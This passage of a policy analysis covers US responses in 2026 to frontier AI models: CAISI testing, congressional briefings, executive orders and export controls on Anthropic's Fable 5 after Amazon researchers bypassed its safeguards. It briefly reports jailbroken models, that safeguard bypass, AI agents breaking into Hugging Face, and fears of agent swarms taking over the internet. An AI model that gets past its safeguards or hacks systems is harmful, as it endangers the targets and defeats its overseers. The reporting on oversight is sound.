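At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible and not to send early versions. A model's abilities can change considerably late in training, so testing an early version may give misleading results. A near-final model is also closest to what users will receive, so evaluators with little time have good reason to concentrate on it.

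The drawback is that officials find out late. By then, a company may have used the model internally for weeks or months, already running risks such as theft of the weights or harmful actions by the model itself. Officials also lose the chance to watch an ability emerge over successive versions, which could help them predict what the next model will do. Agencies that need to repair their own systems get less warning. Once a company has told customers and investors to expect a product, a request for major changes becomes more expensive to grant.

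CAISI's published assessments suggest roughly how much testing fits into 30 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its full assessment 22 days later, on July 8, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment covered general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to manipulation. The one-week assessment of Kimi K3 was preliminary and covered only cyber abilities. Thirty days therefore seems long enough for one broad set of tests, but it leaves about a week to investigate a surprising result, wait for a fix and test again. Evaluators might work faster with the developer's help, or more slowly inside a high-security facility.

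The order itself allows earlier contact, since a developer can ask about a model still under development. But officials could answer such a question after a short conversation or a look at a few benchmark scores, without weeks of access to the model.

### What members of Congress saw in 2026

Legislators learned about the new models mostly from the companies that made them. In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified briefings for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* that the briefings covered the companies' latest models, the models' implications for critical infrastructure security, and White House accusations that China was copying American AI systems. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week.

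Committee members reacted more emotionally to a different briefing that month, on jailbroken models, which users have manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. They saw how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles, another Republican, said that most of what he had seen was "readily off the shelf". The members' alarm is not evidence of a hidden danger, because any determined person could have found what they were shown.

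On May 13, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos Preview live to committee members behind closed doors. A committee aide told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*) that members watched the model find software flaws and reason through them. The aide said the session reinforced how urgently federal agencies need such models, so that they can repair flaws before foreign adversaries or criminals exploit them. Members also asked which agencies were using Mythos, how the United States could keep its lead in computing power, and whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon was getting in the way. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models.

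Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, missed the session, as did Ogles and Delia Ramirez, who lead its cybersecurity subcommittee for their parties, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. All three were among the people best placed to follow up. Committee Democrats were also asking for a classified briefing, which suggests that they expected to learn more from one.

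A live demonstration can show that a model has an ability, but it is weak evidence of how reliable that ability is. The company chooses the task, and a model that succeeds in front of an audience might fail on nine out of ten similar tasks. To judge reliability, legislators would need success rates over many attempts, like those in the Kimi K3 report.

Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA director, had briefed him and the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos. Warner gave no details. The NSA was reportedly already using the model, so Rudd could draw on the agency's own experience. The briefing may therefore have been more informative than a company demonstration, but it is also harder for outsiders to assess.

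In July, OpenAI announced that Sam Altman would brief the administration and legislators the following week on its next family of models. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's public affairs, said the discussion would partly cover the models' effects on work. In the same remarks, he argued for a national standard and a process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was due in Washington that week to promote his own plan for a body to vet models. Company briefings give legislators information they could not easily get elsewhere, but the people giving them are often asking for something at the same time. Even if the information is true, this gives legislators a reason to want CAISI's results alongside the company's.

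### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI has little money for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) argues that the government could fund an adequate testing centre for the price of one F-35A fighter jet. It suggests that Congress raise CAISI's funding or that the Commerce Department move money from elsewhere in its budget. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI, even though the centre tests its models.

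The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. The Commerce Department told The Daily Signal that it had decided to "move in a different direction", and Mitchell reported that the department picked his replacement while Burns was still being onboarded. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post story, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon. Both accounts could be true, since the department gave no reason for the change.

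Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed that he was stepping down, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

Control of the centre has meanwhile moved towards the White House. In April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the same two men. A White House official said poor coordination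 with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That closeness might also help worrying test results reach the president. The critics quoted in the Associated Press story do not cite an evaluation that officials have changed.

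CAISI has always answered to a commerce secretary whom the president appoints, and it needs the companies' goodwill to get their models, so it has never been independent in the way a court or a central bank is. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants Congress to establish CAISI in law. That would make it harder for an administration to close or redirect the centre, but would not by itself reveal whether officials had softened a result.

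## What did US leaders do after the warnings of 2026?

Some US officials knew about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with dangerous new cyber capabilities, about two months before the company announced it to the public. An unnamed official told Politico that they knew in February 2026, and The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* repeats the account without saying who knew or how much they had seen. Anthropic has said only that it discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before the release, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

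### From private knowledge to private warnings

Published accounts give no sign that policy changed in February or March. The first known step by senior leaders came about a week before the announcement, when Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned company heads about the security of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The participants included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. It is unclear why this took until spring. The news may have taken weeks to get from technical staff to the cabinet, or senior officials may have seen no urgency while the model stayed inside one company.

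On April 7, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's sources said the two men wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. Some of the sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to a bank, though one attack on a web browser would have let a hacker's site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

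Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". If he described the arrangement correctly, the government had an informal say over a model's release two months before any order gave it a role.

*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal article by Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), reports that Vance grew more concerned after a White House briefing on the new models. The contents of the briefing are not public. On a call with company heads in April, after the briefing, he said that the models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through cyberattacks that local governments were not equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. Bessent,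 Marco Rubio (by then secretary of state) and Sean Cairncross (the national cyber director) joined the call.

This was probably a separate call from the one before the announcement. Elon Musk took part in the April call but is not on CNBC's list. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* also places it in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor, which suggests it took place after the announcement. Vance had told Douthat a year earlier that the world might soon find it had no cybersecurity, so he already knew of the danger, but the briefing may have persuaded him that it had arrived.

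### The April 17 meeting

Ten days after the bankers' meeting, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Dario Amodei. The government was then fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* said the matter had reached Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and work out which complaints were nonsense. Both sides called the meeting productive. The White House said they had discussed "the balance between advancing innovation and ensuring safety", a description that doesn't indicate what Amodei told them about the model.

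The Treasury and other agencies wanted to use Mythos to strengthen their defences, so Amodei was warning people who were also potential customers. One US official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using the model "to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was working. Another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Anthropic's commercial interest gives officials a reason to check its claims, but the claims could still be true. By then the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, which would have given the government some evidence of its own.

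Officials also tried to slow the spread of the model. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by early May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120. Its author discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic. The White House cited security and also worried that the company lacked the computing power to serve both these organisations and government users, which Anthropic denied.

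### Factions in the administration

Having accepted that the new models could do serious damage, officials disagreed about how far to supervise the companies. Politico's sources, as The Daily Beast relays them, described three camps:

- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI "czar" but still advised the president, wanted less regulation so that US companies could keep ahead of China.
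- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thought the planned order did not go far enough. They feared that rivals would exploit American models.
- Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to keep the government informed, at the companies' discretion. One official described Wiles as "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road".

The Pentagon was cautious mostly because it wanted to keep powerful models away from adversaries. That caution was compatible with its demand that Anthropic drop its own limits on military use, since in both cases the Pentagon wanted the government to have more control.

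Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about how fast to act and who was in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had asked Cairncross to lead its response to Mythos, and that Bessent privately complained he was too slow to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' June article *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The article also reports that several of the administration's AI specialists had left, including Cairncross's head of policy.

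Sacks accepted that the models could find software flaws. But he said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and that he did not think it was one as long as everyone used such tools to improve their defences. His argument depends on defenders acting quickly enough. Bessent was much less confident that they would, at least for banks and infrastructure.

In early May, Hassett compared the planned oversight to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines, a comparison that opponents of the order could easily attack. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy government intervention, said this approach would overturn the president's policy of encouraging growth in AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the administration's new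 direction promising. Ramkumar and colleagues note that Anthropic has given money to a political group Carson helps to run.

### The shelved order and the signed one

Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models before release. A senior White House official told Politico that "all of them" had agreed to take part. The Daily Beast named only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in its account of the talks, so other companies may not have been part of the agreement.

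Hours before the ceremony, Trump called it off. The same official said that Sacks had supported the draft but then "thought better of it" and told the president it was a mistake. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that pressure also came from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to endanger the US lead over China. He gave no new assessment of the risk from Mythos.

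He signed the June order twelve days later, and Lennett calls it nearly identical to the draft. Both versions made the scheme voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, so the ban on an "FDA for AI" was not a concession to the objectors. The main change Lennett identifies is that the period of government access before a model goes to other trusted partners fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30. That left less time for testing, but the classified benchmark and the rest of the structure stayed in place.

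Critics attacked the signed order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said that because it was voluntary it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it would stay voluntary in practice and called it a win for the "military-industrial complex". He feared that officials could use such open-ended orders to influence how companies design their models and even what the models may output. The order does compel very little, but Thierer was thinking about what a company might concede to a government that buys its products and can hurt it by other means.

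The sequence from February to June suggests that private information and publicity together changed policy. Officials had the news for weeks without visible effect, then moved quickly once banks, journalists and foreign governments were also asking about Mythos. No one outside the government can tell how much each influence mattered, because the briefing that alarmed Vance remains private and the public announcement came at almost the same time.

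### What Trump said and did in the autumn

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 8, a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within years, and several current employees agreed. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman supported the idea.

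Trump responded on September 14 with a series of social media posts. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump had met Altman, one of those leaders, the previous week, according to a person familiar with the meeting, but what they discussed is unknown.

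Two weeks later he hosted a group of technology executives at the White House, including Amodei and Musk, who had called for more government oversight, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who considered the risks overblown. On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to write the steps into law later. The accord could produce much new information about how companies manage risk, but the auditors' reports go to the boards, and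 the steps Rugaber and colleagues describe don't require the companies to publish the reports or give them to the government.

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include Emil Michael, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the task force reports to Trump and Wiles and will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Trump may have chosen Clayton because his position gives him access to classified assessments of AI. But Trump described the group's purpose as keeping America in the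 lead and protecting the interests of all Americans, and he may simply trust Clayton to coordinate agencies.

Trump's tone softened after the midterm elections. In an interview with Ross Douthat that CBS broadcast on November 8, he said, "I don't mind guardrails", and he was open to working with Democrats on them. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds his condition that regulation must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to a Bloomberg story that month.

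### Three explanations

The Trump administration's response was inconsistent, perhaps because it had no settled view. It built a classified process for assessing dangerous models, and three months later Trump called fears about AI a hoax. He shelved an order, then signed almost the same text twelve days later. Platformer observed that one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was helping agencies get them. Much of the inconsistency came from disagreement among officials, and Trump's position could depend on who had last called him. Some of his positions did stay the same. He cited the race with China as a reason against strict rules in May, September and November, and every formal scheme he signed was voluntary.

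Another possibility is that the administration took hacking seriously and rejected only the idea that AI might destroy humanity. This fits the events of the spring well. Vance and Bessent spoke about banks, hospitals and water plants, and the benchmark in the June order measures only cyber abilities. It also fits some of the September posts, such as one in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) that mocks the idea of robots marching into cities. On the same day, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which makes little sense if he thought every danger was invented.

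The distinction between hacking and loss of control does not explain everything he wrote. "All other things bad" is broad enough to include cyberattacks, and he rejected every guardrail except himself. The Hugging Face break-in belongs in both categories, because it was a cyberattack carried out by AI agents. Amodei said he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. An official who worries about hacking but dismisses loss of control would have to decide which category such a takeover belongs in.

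The posts may also have been aimed at voters and allies. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as fitting the debate into a familiar political story by adding AI warnings to a list of what he calls hoaxes, alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had just suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Stocks had slipped that morning on the prospect of a slower AI build-out, and Trump was presenting the AI boom as his own achievement. The softer words in November followed an election defeat and came with an offer to the winning party.

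Political messaging can explain almost any statement, which limits its value as an explanation. It is more convincing when a leader's words change but policy doesn't, which is roughly what happened here. Trump did not withdraw the June order when he called the danger a hoax, and he did not propose binding rules when he said he didn't mind guardrails. Concern about hacking explains most of what the administration did in the spring, while the autumn statements seem to have had more to do with politics and China than with any change in the evidence. None of this establishes what Trump privately believes about extinction.

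### Congress after the warnings

Republicans who saw the April demonstration of jailbroken models called for action afterward. August Pfluger told reporters that "guardrails need to be attached", and Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, was also holding private roundtables with technology executives. He spoke of partnership between government and industry, and said the meetings helped ensure that Congress was asking the right questions.

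A public post on X set off the larger reaction in September. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action after the former Anthropic researcher's warning. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

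By then members had proposed or were drafting several responses. Sanders's plan refers to superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

| Proposal | Main backers | Stage by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A federal framework for AI | Jay Obernolte (R) | Introduced in April |
| A human-operated "kill switch" in any AI system | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Introduced |
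| Rules on catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Amy Klobuchar (D), Ted Cruz (R), John Thune (R) | Unpublished draft |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Announced |
| Certification of models, liability, criminal penalties and a new agency | Ro Khanna (D) | Plan posted on X |
| A select committee on AI | Gallego (D), Lieu (D) | Under discussion |

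*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill had a chance of passing before 2027. As Senate majority leader, Thune could bring it to a vote. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft, though the public could not read it. OpenAI was the most supportive. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the negotiations would let the industry police itself.

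The House was less interested. It had four working days left before the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. He spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. Some Democrats were unmoved too. The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, said of the former Anthropic researcher, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

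Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16. He invited Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, published beforehand, points out that no AI company was on the programme, whereas the Senate's 2023 forums had relied heavily on technology executives. The speakers had no product to sell, but two of the three were already known for urging caution, so the list leaned towards one side of the debate. Meeting in private let senators ask basic questions away from the cameras. It did not serve to keep information secret, as classification does, and much of what the speakers knew was already public.

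In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Several Democrats had said in September that they would take up AI once they had a majority, but Hakeem Jeffries, their House leader, had not decided whether to create the select committee. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few races outside some local contests, and that strong legislation was now much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

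### Did briefings change members' positions?

The public record does not show that members of Congress who had seen secret evidence demanded stricter rules than their colleagues. They might be expected to do so if that evidence were much more alarming than the public evidence. The most restrictive proposal came from Sanders, who had earlier asked three AI chief executives to stop building and quoted their public statements to make his case. Garbarino, whose committee received company briefings in April, favoured cooperation with industry. Party leaders in Congress normally receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings, but Thune was helping to write a safety bill while Johnson showed little interest in one.

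This evidence is too thin to settle the question. Nobody has published a full list of who attended which briefing, and Sanders or Khanna may have heard more in private than is known. Party and committee membership also affect what members hear and what they want. Republicans, who were already more wary of regulation, led the committees that arranged much of the access in 2026. A better study would compare the same members before and after a briefing, or compare the votes of those who attended with the votes of similar colleagues who did not. That would require attendance records and a recorded vote on a frontier-model bill.

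In the executive branch, Bessent, Cairncross, Hegseth and Wiles all worked on the response to Mythos and presumably saw much of the same material. They agreed that the cyber danger was real but differed over how fast to move and how much to ask of the companies.

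## What happened when the US restricted a model without publishing its evidence?

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, with its voluntary testing scheme, his administration used export law to restrict two Anthropic models that customers were already using, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models went offline worldwide. The Commerce Department published neither the restriction order nor its evidence, and most people who argued about the decision had never seen the finding it was based on.

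### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the classifiers block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably reach something harmless.

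The US government, UK AISI, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

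Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service. At launch, Amazon advertised the model's "strong safeguards". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of these safeguards, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another purpose. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the finding but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

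It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that one of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but does not report what the companies said.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take them down, and described the problem only as a "national security threat". Dario Amodei argued on several calls that the finding was narrow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

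### Why did Americans lose access too?

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including inside the United States. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The restriction therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not Americans.

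The letter took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The check is even harder when people reach a model through another company's software, as many do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that an office tool might automatically send a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

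Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the restriction used the regulations' definition of a foreign person, which excludes lawful permanent residents as well as US citizens. The finding is based on the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Press accounts disagreed about who could still use the models, and some wrongly said only US citizens could.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company in private that it now needs a licence. It cited as its legal authority 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on the risk of use by foreign military-intelligence services, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told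 a House committee in July that such notices need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

Lawyers doubted that these powers extended this far. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review suggests the government might reply that a rival can copy a model by training on its answers, but considers this argument a stretch. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

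### Three accounts of the danger

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, gave the administration's version on X on June 13. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way to reach Mythos's hacking abilities through the consumer model, and that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The administration, he said, then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks denied any link to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. He also argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

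Anthropic replied that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, which other public models could do just as well. The company said on June 12 that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", although Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

A third account came from a single unnamed source. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports this person's claim that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the export controls.

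| Account | Public evidence | Who could see more | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: a serious bypass that Anthropic would not fix | Sacks's post, officials' remarks and a letter with no technical facts | Amazon, Anthropic and the officials who reviewed the finding | What the government's own assessment found |
| Anthropic: a narrow finding that other models could match | Anthropic's statements, the names of the other models, and one outside expert's opinion | Amazon and the government, which both had the finding | Whether independent testers would get the same results |
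| Unnamed source: a China-linked group had access | One anonymous claim | Possibly the White House | Which group, how it got in, and whether it did |

Officials disagreed on what would end the restrictions. Sacks said they could end once Anthropic repaired the bypass. But an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic had no control over the government's security.

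The NSA reviewed Amazon's finding before the government acted, and officials judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today, citing Politico. Jassy had called only the day before the government acted, so the review almost certainly took no more than a day. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic wrote on June 30 that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published no evaluation of Fable 5 that would show whether Anthropic's summary is fair.

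Anthropic's account became more detailed and slightly less reassuring. On June 12 it said that the technique had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. That comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples did not require an unusually capable model, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the bypass was, because a determined attacker might have achieved more with the same method than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models, but outsiders have no independent evidence of this.

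The claim about China may have some connection to an earlier dispute. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would join Glasswing, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in press accounts denies any such link, and a source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. That story makes Amazon's tip look less decisive, and Gizmodo points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.

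If the Post is right, the bypass may have prompted the controls without being the only reason for them. The inclusion of Mythos 5 fits this reading. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is little reason to restrict a model that had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to selected partners. Officials who distrusted the list of partners would have wanted to restrict it anyway. But the department may have included Mythos 5 simply because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.

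Some claims became stronger as people repeated them. According to Nolan's article, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. Albergotti's Semafor story, as updated on June 13, mentions only a suspicion that such a group had access to Mythos, and does not connect this with the bypass. In the same month, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that, according to The Economist's defence editor, a US official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks. The result may still have been alarming, but a controlled test by the government's own staff is very different from a break-in.

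### The security executives' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of June 14 (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 by June 16. The signers included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. They argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, "without any real risk to justify it" (Fortune, 2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

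The letter's signers knew computer security well but knew little about this finding. Katie Moussouris, a signer who runs the company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report because Anthropic gave it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, and that her colleagues signed the letter without doing so. A Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed by Sy and Hudgins for PBS said that many experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted, so other outside experts may have read it soon after she did.

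Moussouris concluded that the behaviour in the report was ordinary defensive work and that any attempt to remove it would make the model worse at repairing software. Her opinion carries more weight than the other signatures because she had seen the evidence and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and no equally independent expert has given the government's side in public. The rest of the letter is better evidence about the harm the order caused, which the signers could judge without the report. The order also affected the government, since NSA analysts were among those who lost access to Mythos 5.

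### How the models came back

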